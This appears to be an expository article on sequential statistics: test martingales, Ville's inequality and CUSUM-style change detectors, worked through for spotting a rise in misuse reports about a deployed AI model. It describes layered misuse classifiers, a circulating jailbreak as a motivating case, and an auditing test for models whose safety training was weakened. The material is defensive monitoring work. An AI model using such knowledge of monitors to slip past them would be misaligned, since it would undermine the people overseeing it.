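# Test martingales for detecting a rise in misuse reports about a deployed AI model, and what happens when the reports are not independent

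## Misuse reports and the problem of checking them every day

Companies that release an AI model to the public monitor how people use it, because some users seek its help with fraud, computer break-ins, weapons or the exploitation of children. This monitoring produces reports, each a recorded sign of misuse such as an alert from an automatic filter, a complaint from a user or a tip from another company. The reports in order of arrival, or their daily counts, form a report stream, which the provider follows to try to detect a rise in misuse early. Statisticians call this kind of task sequential change detection. They first worked on it for factories, where an inspector wants to know that a machine has slipped out of adjustment before it spoils a week's output.

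One tool for this task is a test martingale, a running score that starts at 1, should on average stay the same while nothing has changed, and tends to grow once reports arrive faster than before. A monitor can check the score after every report without raising the probability of a false alarm, which ordinary statistical tests do not allow. This guarantee depends on assumptions about how reports arrive, and misuse data are likely to violate them because traffic grows, a single attacker can trigger dozens of reports, investigations uncover further cases, and attackers change their habits once they start losing their accounts.

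Suppose a provider's model receives an average of 20 misuse reports a day when misuse is at its usual level (the baseline rate). Then a new jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past the model's safeguards, begins to circulate, and the average rises to 30. The provider wants to detect the rise within days, but will accept only one false alarm in 1,000 days because every alarm pulls investigators off other work.

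### Where reports come from

A classifier is a program that reads a conversation, or the model's internal state during it, and scores how harmful the exchange looks. It raises a flag when the score passes a chosen threshold. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that reads a language model's internal activations at every token (a word or piece of a word) and flags the session at the first token whose score passes the threshold. With the threshold set to flag at most 5% of a set of difficult but harmless sessions, the classifier caught 93.1% of the harmful passages in the test data, while a second language model reading the text caught 72.7%. The choice of threshold depends partly on staffing. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026), monitors score suspicion from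 1 to 10, and a provider adjusts the threshold according to how many false positives its human reviewers can get through.

Providers use several layers of classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one classifier screens every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a second, which is more accurate but uses more compute. In one version, about 10% of traffic went on to the second stage. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes a further layer, in which offline monitors periodically search stored logs for what the real-time filters missed. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, runs several classifiers at once, each looking for one type of harm, according to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). It also compares uploaded images with databases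 of known child abuse material using hashes, which are digital fingerprints of files. One conversation can therefore set off several flags at different times, and the provider has to decide whether to count them as one report or several.

User complaints reach a provider through forms, dedicated email addresses and bug bounties, which pay people for finding faults. Sidhu and colleagues reviewed the published safety frameworks of eleven developers. Six explicitly included a reporting channel and eight a bounty programme, though a framework may not describe everything a company does. Complaints matter because automatic detection has gaps. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automatic monitors, had reported 38.3% of production incidents. Those incidents were operational failures of all kinds, so the figure is only a rough guide to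 misuse. The volume of complaints depends on how many people notice a problem, know where to report it and make the effort to do so.

Tips come from outside the company, and one tip can reveal far more than one ordinary flag. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes an investigation of a scam operation in Cambodia that began with a lead from WhatsApp and ended with OpenAI banning a coordinated network of ChatGPT accounts. The provider would record this as one tip and many bans.

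Account bans differ from other entries because the provider bans an account only after seeing some other sign of misuse. In Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, detection is followed by investigation, then attribution where the evidence allows, and then the ban. A stream that counts both the flags and the ban they led to counts the same misuse twice. The ban is also dated to the decision, which may be weeks after the misuse.

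### What a count of reports leaves open

The number of reports can be a poor measure of misuse. Suppose the provider's classifier checks 40,000 sessions a day, of which 5 are harmful. It catches 4 of the 5 and wrongly flags 0.04% of the rest, or about 16 sessions, which gives the 20 reports a day of the running example. If misuse doubles, the classifier catches 8 harmful sessions and the count rises only to 24. With the same classifier, harmful sessions would have to rise to 17 or 18 a day to produce 30 reports. A retrained classifier that wrongly flags 0.065% of harmless sessions would also produce 30 reports a day, with no change in misuse.

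The numbers are invented, but shifts of this size do happen. On production traffic, the newest system of Cunningham and colleagues flagged 0.05% of exchanges, while its predecessor had refused 0.38%. A provider that replaced the older system with the newer one could see its flags fall by about 87% even if its users behaved as before. The provider also has no fixed standard to check the flags against. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) notes that there is no agreed formal definition of safety for language models, so in practice "safety" means whatever the deployed classifier flags.

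The US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) collects reports of child sexual abuse material from online services and the public. NCMEC counted 4,700 reports connected to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Most of the 22-fold rise from 2024 to 2025 had nothing to do with misuse of a deployed model. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* attributes more than 1.1 million of the 2025 reports to Amazon, which had been scanning web material before training its own models on it. Amazon later had people review these reports, judged 99.60% to be false positives and retracted 1,093,671, leaving 4,376. A post at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society complained that when 380,000 of Amazon's reports first became news, neither the press nor NCMEC explained what the number meant. Without Amazon's scan, some 400,000 reports remain for 2025, about six times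 the 2024 figure.

Anthropic's figures for banned accounts are harder to interpret. Anthropic (2025) covers the first half of 2025, and updates in January (Anthropic, 2026) and July (Anthropic, 2026) continued the series.

| Half-year | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans overturned on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 |
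| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, but the table is not enough to work out how much misuse grew. More users, better detection, or a few operators opening accounts in bulk could also have raised the number. The stated grounds for a ban widened too. In August 2025 Anthropic mentioned only its usage policy, but from January 2026 it also listed its terms of service and its rules on supported countries. Anthropic overturned bans in about 3% of appeals in both halves of 2025 and about 11% in 2026, which suggests that the mix of bans, or their accuracy, also changed.

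Repeats also make report counts harder to interpret. Only 48% of the images that online services sent to NCMEC in 2025 were unique. Sidhu and colleagues say it is an open problem whether a recurring failure should count as one incident or many.

Despite these problems, a rise from 20 to 30 reports is a reason to investigate, provided that the counting rules stayed the same. A statistical monitor can at best establish that reports, not necessarily misuse itself, have become more frequent than chance would explain, so somebody then has to find out why.

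### The statistical terms

"More frequent than chance would explain" needs a precise statement of what chance would do, and a handful of terms go into it.

The *history* is everything the monitor has observed before the current period. On Thursday morning it contains the counts for Monday to Wednesday, say 18, 23 and 20, and anything else the provider logged, such as traffic volume or classifier updates.

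The *conditional mean* is the expected value of the next count given the history. If busy days don't affect the days after them, the conditional mean for Thursday is 20 whatever happened on Wednesday. If a busy day tends to be followed by another, Thursday's conditional mean might be 26 after a Wednesday with 35 reports.

*Independence* means that earlier counts carry no information about later ones. Reports are independent when they result from strangers who happen to try forbidden requests on different days, but not when they result from members of one group working through the same leaked prompt.

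A stream of reports is *stationary* if its statistical behaviour does not change over time. A stream that averages 24 reports on weekdays and 10 on weekend days is not stationary, even though it averages 20 a day over each week. *Regime-Conditional Verification* assumes that the traffic of a deployed application is not stationary.

*Exchangeability* means that every ordering of the observations is equally probable, so the daily counts 18, 23, 20 are as probable as 23, 20, 18. Independent counts from one fixed distribution are always exchangeable, but exchangeable counts need not be independent. For example, if a coin toss on the first of the month sets the average at 15 or 25 for the whole month, all orders of the daily counts are equally probable, but a count of 30 on the first day makes high counts later in the month more likely.

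A *Poisson count* is the number of events in a period when many people each have a tiny chance of causing one, independently of each other. If the mean is 20 reports a day, the probability of exactly k reports is e^(−20) · 20^k / k!. The variance of a Poisson count equals its mean, so the standard deviation here is √20, or about 4.5. About 94% of days have between 12 and 28 reports.

The null hypothesis of the running example is the simplest version of "nothing has changed", in which the daily counts are independent Poisson counts with mean 20. This is a convenient starting point but an optimistic one, given what goes into a real stream of reports.

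### Why a daily significance test fails

An ordinary significance test uses a threshold that the data would cross with at most a small probability, usually 5%, if the null hypothesis were true. This works for a single day, but false alarms accumulate when the provider repeats the test every day. If the daily tests are independent and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. Over 1,000 days, the provider should expect about 50 false alarms, although it was willing to accept only one.

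Since reports come in whole numbers, the test in the running example is a little stricter. The lowest threshold that keeps the daily error under 5% is 29 reports. A stable stream reaches that threshold on 3.4% of days, so the test still raises a false alarm about once every 29 days.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but slows detection. With a threshold of 36 reports a day, a stable stream sets off the alarm on about 0.08% of days, or once in roughly 1,240 days, which meets the provider's target. But if the average rises to 30, each day has only about a 16% chance of reaching 36. The alarm then takes 6.4 days on average, during which about 64 extra reports come in, and about one such rise in twenty goes unnoticed for more than 17 days. The rule is slow because it checks each day's count separately. For example, four days with 31, 28, 33 and 30 reports don't set off the alarm, even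 though they total 122 where the provider expected 80. A stable stream would produce a total that high in fewer than one in 10,000 four-day periods.

So the provider may prefer to add the counts up and test the running total each morning. After n days the expected total is 20n, with a standard deviation of √(20n), and a two-sided test at 5% raises the alarm when the total is more than 1.96 standard deviations from the expected value. The total after 11 days includes the total after 10, and the two deviations, each divided by its own standard deviation, have a correlation of √(10/11), about 0.95. A total that raises no alarm one day will usually raise none the next, so false alarms accumulate more slowly than with separate tests. Treating the totals as normally distributed, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 8% after two daily tests, 14% after five, 19% after ten, 25% after twenty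 and 32% after fifty. After a month it is between a quarter and a third, far below the 79% for separate daily tests but far above the nominal 5%. If the testing never stops, the chance approaches 100%, because the law of the iterated logarithm, a theorem about random sums, implies that the standardised total will eventually exceed any fixed limit.

A provider could fix the number of looks in advance and divide the 5% among them. This works for a clinical trial with four planned analyses, but a deployed model has no planned end date, and a provider would not want to delay an urgent look because it was not scheduled. Lindon, who works at Netflix, describes a similar problem with canary tests, in which a company sends a new version of its software to a small random group of devices and monitors them in real time so that it can call off the release if performance gets worse. Methods that allow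 only a few planned analyses suit this poorly, so Lindon argues for tests that keep their error guarantee under continuous monitoring. Canary tests have an advantage over misuse monitoring because other devices run the old version at the same time and serve as a comparison. A misuse monitor can usually compare new reports only with past ones, which reporting delays or a burst of media attention may already have distorted.

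A suitable rule for the provider would add up evidence from day to day, as the running total does, and keep its error guarantee no matter how often someone looks or when they stop. Statisticians call such rules anytime-valid. Test martingales give such rules through a theorem called Ville's inequality.

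## How a test martingale turns reports into evidence

### The score as a bettor's wealth

A test martingale is easiest to understand as a bettor's wealth. The bettor suspects that reports no longer arrive at the baseline rate, starts with a stake of 1, and bets on each day's count at odds that would be fair under the null hypothesis that nothing has changed. If that hypothesis is true, the bettor can get rich only by luck, so greater wealth is stronger evidence against it.

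For example, suppose the null hypothesis is that a coin is fair, and the bettor suspects that it lands heads 60% of the time. On each toss, the bettor puts 60% of the current wealth on heads and 40% on tails, and the winning bet returns twice its stake. Heads therefore multiplies the wealth by 1.2, and tails by 0.8. If the coin is fair, the average factor is 1. If it lands heads 60% of the time, the average factor is 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 1.04, and the wealth tends to grow.

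With reports, the bettor chooses a rule each morning that assigns a factor to every count the day might bring. Write L_t for the factor that day t's count produces. The score after t days is the product

M_t = L_1 × L_2 × … × L_t, with M_0 = 1.

The factors must never be negative, and under the null hypothesis the expected value of L_t given the history must be at most 1. If that expected value is exactly 1 every day, the score is a test martingale. If it is sometimes lower, the score is a test supermartingale, and the bettor is playing at slightly unfavourable odds. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, describe the factor as the payout of a ticket that costs 1. The bettor may pick a different ticket every morning based on everything that has happened so far, but has to pick it before the day's count comes in.

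The first condition rules out debt, so the bettor can lose at most the original stake of 1. With unlimited credit, a gambler could almost certainly end up ahead, even in a fair game, by doubling the bet after every loss. Casino players call this strategy martingaling, and it fails without credit.

### Ville's inequality

Ville's inequality puts a number on how unlikely a large fortune is. For any α between 0 and 1, if the null hypothesis is true,

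P(M_t ≥ 1/α on at least one day t) ≤ α.

With α = 0.001, the probability that the score ever reaches 1,000 is at most 0.1%, however many years the monitoring lasts. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) gives the simpler example of a gambler who makes a series of fair bets and has at most an even chance of ever doubling the money.

The proof below is much the same as the one in *SCARCE* (2026). Let T be the first day on which the score reaches 1/α, with T infinite if that never happens, and let N be any fixed number of days.

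1. On the morning of day t the bettor already knows M_{t−1}. The expected value of M_t given the history is therefore M_{t−1} times the expected value of L_t given the history, which is at most M_{t−1}.
2. Suppose the bettor stops betting once the score reaches 1/α, so that every later factor is 1. The bettor knows each morning whether this has happened. The expected factor is still at most 1 every day, so the expected wealth on day N is at most 1.
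3. By day N the bettor has either stopped with at least 1/α or is still playing with at least 0. The expected wealth is therefore at least (1/α) × P(T ≤ N).
4. Steps 2 and 3 together give (1/α) × P(T ≤ N) ≤ 1, or P(T ≤ N) ≤ α. This holds for every N, so the probability of ever reaching 1/α is at most α as well.

Step 2 works for any stopping rule that uses only the history. The provider may stop because the score is high or because the analyst goes on holiday, and the expected score at that point is still at most 1. Statisticians call any nonnegative score with this property an e-process. Test martingales and test supermartingales are e-processes, and Ville's inequality holds for all e-processes.

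This guarantee is stricter than the provider's requirement of at most one false alarm in 1,000 days, because it limits the chance of any false alarm over the monitor's whole life to 0.1%. The next section uses the difference to restart the score.

### From a 1939 thesis to present-day tests

The French mathematician Jean Ville arrived at this result while studying what makes a sequence random. Richard von Mises had defined probability as the limit of a frequency, and required that nobody could change the limit by selecting trials based on earlier results. In *Summary of the scientific work of Mr. Jean Ville* (2009), written in 1955 and translated by Glenn Shafer, Ville recalls reading this requirement to mean that nobody can profit from a fair game by choosing which rounds to play. Ville then let the gambler change the size of the bets too. This stronger requirement excluded sequences that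 von Mises had allowed, such as those in which the frequency of heads approaches its limit from one side only.

The inequality appeared in Ville's 1939 book. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform Chernoff bounds via nonnegative supermartingales*, trace it to page 101 and note that later writers often credited it to Joseph Doob, although Doob acknowledged Ville's priority. Abraham Wald developed sequential tests in the 1940s, and Herbert Robbins and colleagues later designed tests that could run indefinitely. According to Ramdas and colleagues, these open-ended methods remained a niche until about 2017.

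Aaditya Ramdas, Peter Grünwald, Vladimir Vovk and Glenn Shafer, who wrote that survey, have done much of the work since. Shafer and Vovk rebuilt probability theory around a game in which Forecaster announces probabilities, Skeptic bets against them and Reality decides the outcome. In misuse monitoring, the baseline model supplies Forecaster's probabilities and the monitor places Skeptic's bets. Grünwald, Ramdas and others extended the method to null hypotheses that contain many possible distributions, where a bet has to be fair or unfavourable under all of them.

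### The factor for daily counts

The usual choice of factor is the likelihood ratio. It divides the probability of the observed count if the average has risen to λ1 by the probability of the same count if the average is still λ0. For Poisson counts,

L(x) = [e^(−λ1) · λ1^x / x!] ÷ [e^(−λ0) · λ0^x / x!] = e^(−(λ1−λ0)) · (λ1/λ0)^x.

In the running example λ0 is 20 and λ1 is 30, so L(x) = e^(−10) · 1.5^x. Each report multiplies the score by 1.5, and each day divides it by e^10, about 22,000. A day with 20 reports therefore multiplies the score by 0.15, and a day with 30 multiplies it by 8.7. The score rises only on days with at least 25 reports.

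To check that the bet is fair, multiply the factor for each count by the probability of that count under the null hypothesis, and add up the results:

Σ e^(−10) · 1.5^x · e^(−20) · 20^x / x! = Σ e^(−30) · 30^x / x! = 1.

The terms in the second sum are the probabilities of a Poisson count with mean 30, so they add up to 1. Ramdas and colleagues point out that, conversely, every factor with an expected value of exactly 1 is the likelihood ratio for some alternative, so choosing a bet also means choosing an alternative to the null hypothesis.

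The four days with 31, 28, 33 and 30 reports, all below the daily threshold of 36, give factors of 13.1, 3.9, 29.4 and 8.7. The score rises from 1 to 13, then to 51, 1,484 and 12,922. It passes 1,000 on the third day.

Logarithms turn the product into a sum, which makes it easier to see how fast the score grows. The natural logarithm of the factor is 0.405x − 10. If the average is 30, the logarithm of the score grows by an average of 2.16 a day. If the average is still 20, it falls by an average of 1.89 a day. The threshold of 1,000 has a logarithm of 6.9, which takes a little over three days to reach at the average growth rate. Since the score can only be checked at whole days and usually jumps well past the threshold, the alarm takes about four days on average when the betting starts on the day of the rise, compared with 6.4 days for the daily threshold.

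Ramdas and colleagues explain that, when the alternative is true, no other fair bet has a higher expected logarithm than the likelihood ratio, so none grows faster. A test based on it can need far fewer observations than a fixed-sample test. The textbook *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) reports a simulation of the coin above, with error rates of 5% in both directions. The best fixed-sample test needed 280 tosses. A test that stopped when the score reached 20 or fell to 0.05 needed an average of 139 tosses when the coin was biased and 138 when it was fair.

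When the report rate is stable, the score falls on about 84% of days, those with 24 reports or fewer. On the other 16% it rises, sometimes a hundredfold or more, which keeps its expected value at 1. A typical path still heads towards zero. After 30 ordinary days the logarithm of the score is around −57, so if reports then rose to 30 a day, the score would take almost a month just to return to 1. The practical reason for restarting the score is to avoid this delay.

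### How close the bound is to the truth

Ville's inequality gives an upper limit, and the true false-alarm probability can be well below it. de la Peña, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values*, account for the whole difference. For a threshold b and a horizon of N days, they prove that

1 = b · P(T ≤ N) + V + D + R.

V is the expected overshoot, the amount by which the score exceeds b when it first crosses. D is the expected loss from unfavourable odds before the crossing. R is the expected wealth on paths that have not crossed by day N. Ville's inequality follows because none of the three terms can be negative.

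In the running example, D is zero because the odds are exactly fair, and R shrinks to zero over time. Only the overshoot remains, and it is large because a single day can multiply the score by 10 or more. Under a standard overshoot approximation, the true probability of ever reaching 1,000 is about 3 in 10,000, less than a third of the bound. Ramdas and colleagues call the inequality "quite tight" in practice, which overstates how tight it is for a score that moves once a day in such big steps.

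The provider could use this slack to lower the threshold to about 300. That would still keep the probability of a false alarm at 0.1%, and the score would reach the threshold roughly half a day sooner. But the lower threshold depends on the exact Poisson probability of every count. The threshold of 1,000 requires only that each factor have an expected value of at most 1, so it leaves more room for error in the model.

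Updating the score after every report removes most of the slack in the false-alarm bound without changing the threshold. *Anytime-Valid Continuous-Time Confidence Processes for Inhomogeneous Poisson Processes* (Lindon and Kallus, 2024) works out this version for streams such as crash reports and customer support calls. In the running example, the score jumps by a factor of 1.5 at each report and decays smoothly in between, at a rate that would divide it by e^10 over a full day without reports. When the score first crosses 1,000, it can be no higher than 1,500, so the true false-alarm probability is between 0.067% and 0.1%. Lindon and Kallus state their bound as an equality, which is slightly too strong because the score would have to land exactly on the threshold each time.

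### The factor for yes/no flags

A provider that logs every session, flagged or not, can bet on one session at a time. Let p0 be the probability of a flag under the null hypothesis and p1 the higher probability that the bettor suspects. The factor is

p1/p0 for a flagged session, and (1 − p1)/(1 − p0) for an unflagged one.

The expected value under the null hypothesis is p0 · (p1/p0) + (1 − p0) · (1 − p1)/(1 − p0) = p1 + (1 − p1) = 1, so the bet is fair.

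The classifier in the running example checks 40,000 sessions a day, so twenty flags a day means p0 = 0.0005 and thirty means p1 = 0.00075. Each flag multiplies the score by 1.5, and each unflagged session multiplies it by about 0.99975. Over a day, 20 flags give a combined factor of 0.15 and 30 flags give 8.7, the same as the Poisson factor to two digits. The two versions give different results when the number of sessions changes, because only the yes/no score takes that number into account.

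### When the new rate is unknown

To bet on 30, the provider has to guess how large the rise will be. A wrong guess doesn't affect the false-alarm guarantee, but it can make the score grow slowly or even make it useless. If the average rises only to 25, the logarithm of the score grows by 0.14 a day, and the score takes about 50 days to reach the threshold. If the average rises to 24, the logarithm falls by 0.27 a day, and the score will probably shrink toward zero even though reports are 20% above the baseline.

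One remedy is for the provider to divide the stake, which could mean putting a third on each of the rates 25, 30 and 40 and running three scores side by side. The average of the scores starts at 1 and is also a test martingale, since an average of fair bets is fair. It is always at least a third of the highest score. If the true average is 30, dividing the stake lowers the score by at most a factor of 3 compared with staking everything on 30, which is about half a day of growth. If the new rate is 25 instead, the part of the stake on 25 grows by 0.58 a day on the logarithmic scale.

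Ville took the idea from a remark by Laplace. Suppose a coin's probability of heads is equally likely to be 0.55 or 0.45. Betting on a single toss offers no advantage, but two heads in a row have a probability of 0.2525, compared with 0.25 for a fair coin. A gambler who bets one dollar on heads and, if that bet wins, two dollars on heads again gains one cent on average without knowing which way the coin is biased.

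A bettor can also spread the stake over a continuous range of rates. Lindon and Kallus let the new rate be the baseline times an unknown multiplier, and spread the stake over the multiplier according to a gamma distribution with mean 1 and variance 1/φ. The provider chooses φ in advance. If n reports have arrived when the baseline predicted Λ, the score is

M = [φ^φ / (φ + Λ)^(φ+n)] · [Γ(φ + n) / Γ(φ)] · e^Λ,

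where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole. The formula needs only the running total of reports and the total that the baseline predicted. Lindon and Kallus prove that the logarithm of this score eventually grows at the same daily rate as if the bettor had known the new average from the start, 2.16 in the running example.

*Optimal Priors for Betting Tests with Bounded Payoffs* (2026) uses the same argument for observations that lie between fixed limits. The wealth from each fixed bet is a martingale, and so is a weighted average of them, which starts at 1, so Ville's inequality applies. The bettor has to choose the weights before seeing the data. The inequality does not cover someone who waits to see which rate did best and then claims to have bet everything on it.

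The other remedy is to estimate the new rate from past days and bet on the estimate. Wald suggested this in passing in 1947, and Ramdas and colleagues call it the plug-in method. One simple version averages the daily counts so far, including the baseline of 20 as one extra day. On the first day the estimate equals the baseline, so the bettor places no bet. After 31 reports that day, the estimate rises to 25.5, which becomes λ1 for the second day.

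The table shows how the methods do on the same four days. The gamma mixture uses φ = 4.

| Day | Reports | All on 30 | Split over 25, 30 and 40 | Gamma mixture | Estimate from past days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 13 | 8.1 | 3.0 | 1 |
| 2 | 28 | 51 | 26 | 9.2 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 33 | 1,484 | 593 | 204 | 57 |
| 4 | 30 | 12,922 | 4,796 | 1,546 | 465 |

The bettor who guessed 30 crosses 1,000 on the third day, and both mixtures cross it on the fourth. The plug-in score needs at least one more day. The gamma mixture does worse than the three-way split partly because it places more than half its stake on rates below the baseline. A provider might accept this because that stake helps detect a sudden fall in reports, which can mean that a classifier has stopped working.

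The estimate for each day must not use that day's count. If it did, the factor for x reports would be e^(−(x−20)) · (x/20)^x, which is never below 1, so the score could never fall. The factor's expected value under the null hypothesis would be infinite. Ramdas and colleagues warn of another danger, which they call "betting the farm". In a stream with few reports, an estimate based only on past counts may be zero after several days without reports. The next report would then multiply the score by zero, and no later evidence could raise it again. Counting the baseline as one day of data keeps the estimate above zero.

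In one of Ville's own examples for yes/no data, a bettor who has seen r heads in n tosses places the fraction (r + 1)/(n + 2) of the capital on heads and the rest on tails. This looks like an estimate from past tosses, and it produces exactly the same wealth as spreading the stake evenly over all possible probabilities of heads. An even spread suits misuse flags badly because it puts nearly all of the stake on flag rates far above one in 2,000. Lindon and Malek (2020), in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data*, let the user concentrate the stake near the null value and extend the method to any number of categories. In one simulation, the null hypothesis gave three categories shares of 10%, 40% and 50%, while the true shares were 10%, 30% and 60%. The method's score crossed the 5% threshold after 144 observations.

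### Where independence comes in

So far the running example has assumed independent Poisson counts, but the proof of Ville's inequality never mentions them. Its four steps use the following:

| Step of the proof | What it uses |
|---|---|
| 1. The expected score tomorrow is at most today's score | Today's score is part of the history, and the expected factor given the history is at most 1 |
| 2. The bettor stops at the first crossing | The history shows whether the score has crossed |
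| 3. Paths that never cross count as zero or more | The factors are never negative |
| 4. The bound holds for unlimited time | No further property of the data |

The only statistical assumption is the one in the first row. The counts may depend on one another and follow a different distribution every day, as long as the expected factor, given everything known that morning, is at most 1. *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022) states this condition in a lemma about products of nonnegative factors.

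For example, suppose the provider bans many accounts after a busy day, and this lowers the next day's mean count from 20 to 18. The counts are now neither independent nor identically distributed. If the next count is Poisson with mean 18 given the history, the expected value of e^(−10) · 1.5^x is e^(−1), or about 0.37. This is below 1, so the bettor loses on average that day and the guarantee still holds. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* proves more generally that a likelihood ratio built against the highest rate the null hypothesis allows remains valid for every lower rate.

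Dependence in the other direction breaks the guarantee. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a busy Wednesday raises Thursday's conditional mean to 26 while the long-run average stays at 20. If Thursday's count is Poisson given the history, the expected factor is e^3, or about 20, instead of 1. Quieter days that later bring the average back to 20 don't restore the guarantee, because the bound requires the condition to hold each morning, given what has already happened.

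de la Peña and colleagues also work out how much protection is left when the odds favour the bettor. If A is the total expected gain before the crossing, the probability of reaching b is at most (1 + A)/b. Suppose that the first day of monitoring has a mean of 26 and every later day is back to an independent Poisson count with mean 20. Then A is about 19, and the bound at a threshold of 1,000 goes from 0.1% to 2%. A few such days in a row would push it past 100%, where it says nothing.

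A modeller can use independence to justify the condition in the first row. If the counts are independent, a factor with an expected value of 1 also has an expected value of 1 given the history. Lindon and Malek assume independent observations under the null hypothesis for this reason. The assumption lets a modeller check the factor against one fixed distribution instead of every possible history.

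The factors multiplied together in a betting score do not have to be independent. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) uses such a score to test whether a language model's behaviour has changed, by comparing its outputs with those of a reference model. In tests on models whose safety training had been weakened by further training, the score caught even the least altered versions of Llama 3 in almost 80% of runs. The paper's proof treats past wealth and the new factor as independent in order to multiply their expected values. They generally are not independent, because a neural network trained on the earlier outputs chooses each new bet. The conclusion still holds if each batch of prompts is a fresh draw, because the new factor then has an expected value of at most 1 whatever the network has learned.

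Other results have also dropped the independence assumption. In 1963 Wassily Hoeffding bounded the probability that a sum of independent, bounded steps strays far from its expected value by a given time. According to Howard and colleagues, David Blackwell obtained the same bound in 1997 for all times at once, replacing independence with only the requirement that each step have an expected value of zero given the past. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2023), in *E-detectors*, build change detectors without assuming that the observations before the change are independent or identically distributed.

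For the provider, this makes it difficult to define the "history", which has to include everything that influences the bets or the decision to stop. Suppose an analyst knows that an investigation will file 40 reports tomorrow, and so raises tonight's bet. Given what the analyst knows, the expected factor is far above 1, even if the past counts alone would suggest an ordinary day.

The condition also applies to the factor, so a conditional mean of 20 reports is not enough for the Poisson factor. Because 1.5^x grows so steeply, a few very high days outweigh many low ones. If the count were 0 or 40 with equal probability every day, its mean would be 20, but the expected factor would be about 250. Clustered misuse reports produce counts like these, and testing them requires a factor that assumes only a mean.

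## From a single test to a change detector

### Why one long-running score reacts too late

A provider that starts a test martingale on the day it releases a model may wait months or years for a rise in misuse, and the martingale keeps shrinking while reports stay at their usual rate. After 365 days at 20 reports a day, its logarithm is near −690. If reports then rise to 30 a day, the martingale needs about 319 days to return to its starting value of 1 and another three to reach the threshold of 1,000. By then, more than 3,000 extra reports have come in.

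The score reacts so late because it compares only two explanations of the whole record, that the average has been 20 since the first day or that it has been 30. A year of ordinary days is overwhelming evidence against an average of 30 over the whole record. The score does not consider the true explanation, which is an average of 20 for a year and 30 since yesterday.

Restarting the score on the first of every month would limit how far it could fall. But if reports rose on the 20th, its logarithm would already be near −36, and it would not recover before the next restart. The alarm would come around the 4th of the following month, two weeks after the rise.

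### A new score every morning

The provider can instead start a new score each day and keep updating the old ones. On day n it has n scores, one for each day on which the rise might have begun. The score that started on day j is L_j × L_{j+1} × … × L_n, where L_i is the factor for day i from the previous section. There are two common ways to combine the n scores.

The Shiryaev–Roberts method adds the scores up. Each morning the provider adds a fresh stake of 1 to the total, and that day's factor multiplies everything:

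M_n = L_n · (M_{n−1} + 1), with M_0 = 0.

CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", keeps only the highest score. If yesterday's best score is below 1, a fresh start is better, so

M_n = L_n · max(M_{n−1}, 1), with M_0 = 0.

For either method, the provider needs to store only yesterday's total or maximum, not the individual scores. The name CUSUM comes from the logarithmic version, a running sum that resets to zero whenever it drops below zero. Page introduced CUSUM in the 1950s, and Shiryaev and Roberts worked on the other method, which uses the total, in the 1960s. According to *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021), Page arrived at CUSUM heuristically, and others later proved how close to optimal it is.

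The table follows both methods through two ordinary days and three days at the raised rate.

| Day | Reports | Day's factor | Single score from day 1 | Sum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 18 | 0.067 | 0.023 | 0.09 | 0.067 |
| 3 | 31 | 13.1 | 0.30 | 14.2 | 13.1 |
| 4 | 33 | 29.4 | 8.7 | 448 | 384 |
| 5 | 30 | 8.7 | 76 | about 3,900 | about 3,340 |

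Both combined scores pass 1,000 on day five, the third day of the rise. The single score has reached only 76 by then, even though just two quiet days had lowered it. About 3,340 of the final sum comes from the score that started on day three, so investigators can use that day as a first guess at when the rise began.

A long quiet period no longer delays the detection of a later rise. If exactly 20 reports arrive every day, the sum settles at about 0.18, whether the monitor has run for a month or ten years.

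### The average run length

Suppose the provider raises the alarm when the combined score first reaches 1/α. The average run length is the expected time until that alarm when nothing has changed. Shin and colleagues prove that the average run length is at least 1/α, so a threshold of 1,000 meets the provider's limit of one false alarm in 1,000 days.

In the proof, the sum represents the wealth of a bettor who adds one unit of money every morning. Let T be the day of the alarm and N any fixed number of days.

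1. On the morning of day n the bettor has M_{n−1} + 1. While nothing has changed, the expected factor given the history is at most 1, so the expected wealth that evening is at most M_{n−1} + 1.
2. Suppose the bettor stops at the alarm or on day N, whichever comes first. The bettor has then paid in one unit for each day of play. By step 1, the expected final wealth is at most the expected number of days played, E[min(T, N)].
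3. If the alarm has come by day N, the wealth is at least 1/α. Otherwise it is at least 0. Therefore (1/α) · P(T ≤ N) ≤ E[min(T, N)] ≤ E[T].
4. If there is any chance that the alarm never comes, the average run length is infinite and there is nothing left to prove. If the alarm is certain to come eventually, P(T ≤ N) approaches 1 as N grows, and step 3 becomes 1/α ≤ E[T].

The maximum never exceeds the sum, so it never reaches the threshold before the sum does, and its average run length is at least as long.

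Shin and colleagues call a nonnegative score M an e-detector if, as long as nothing has changed, E[M_τ] ≤ E[τ] for every stopping time τ. The limit on an e-detector's expected value grows by one with each day of monitoring, whereas the limit for an e-process stays at 1. The sum and the maximum are both e-detectors.

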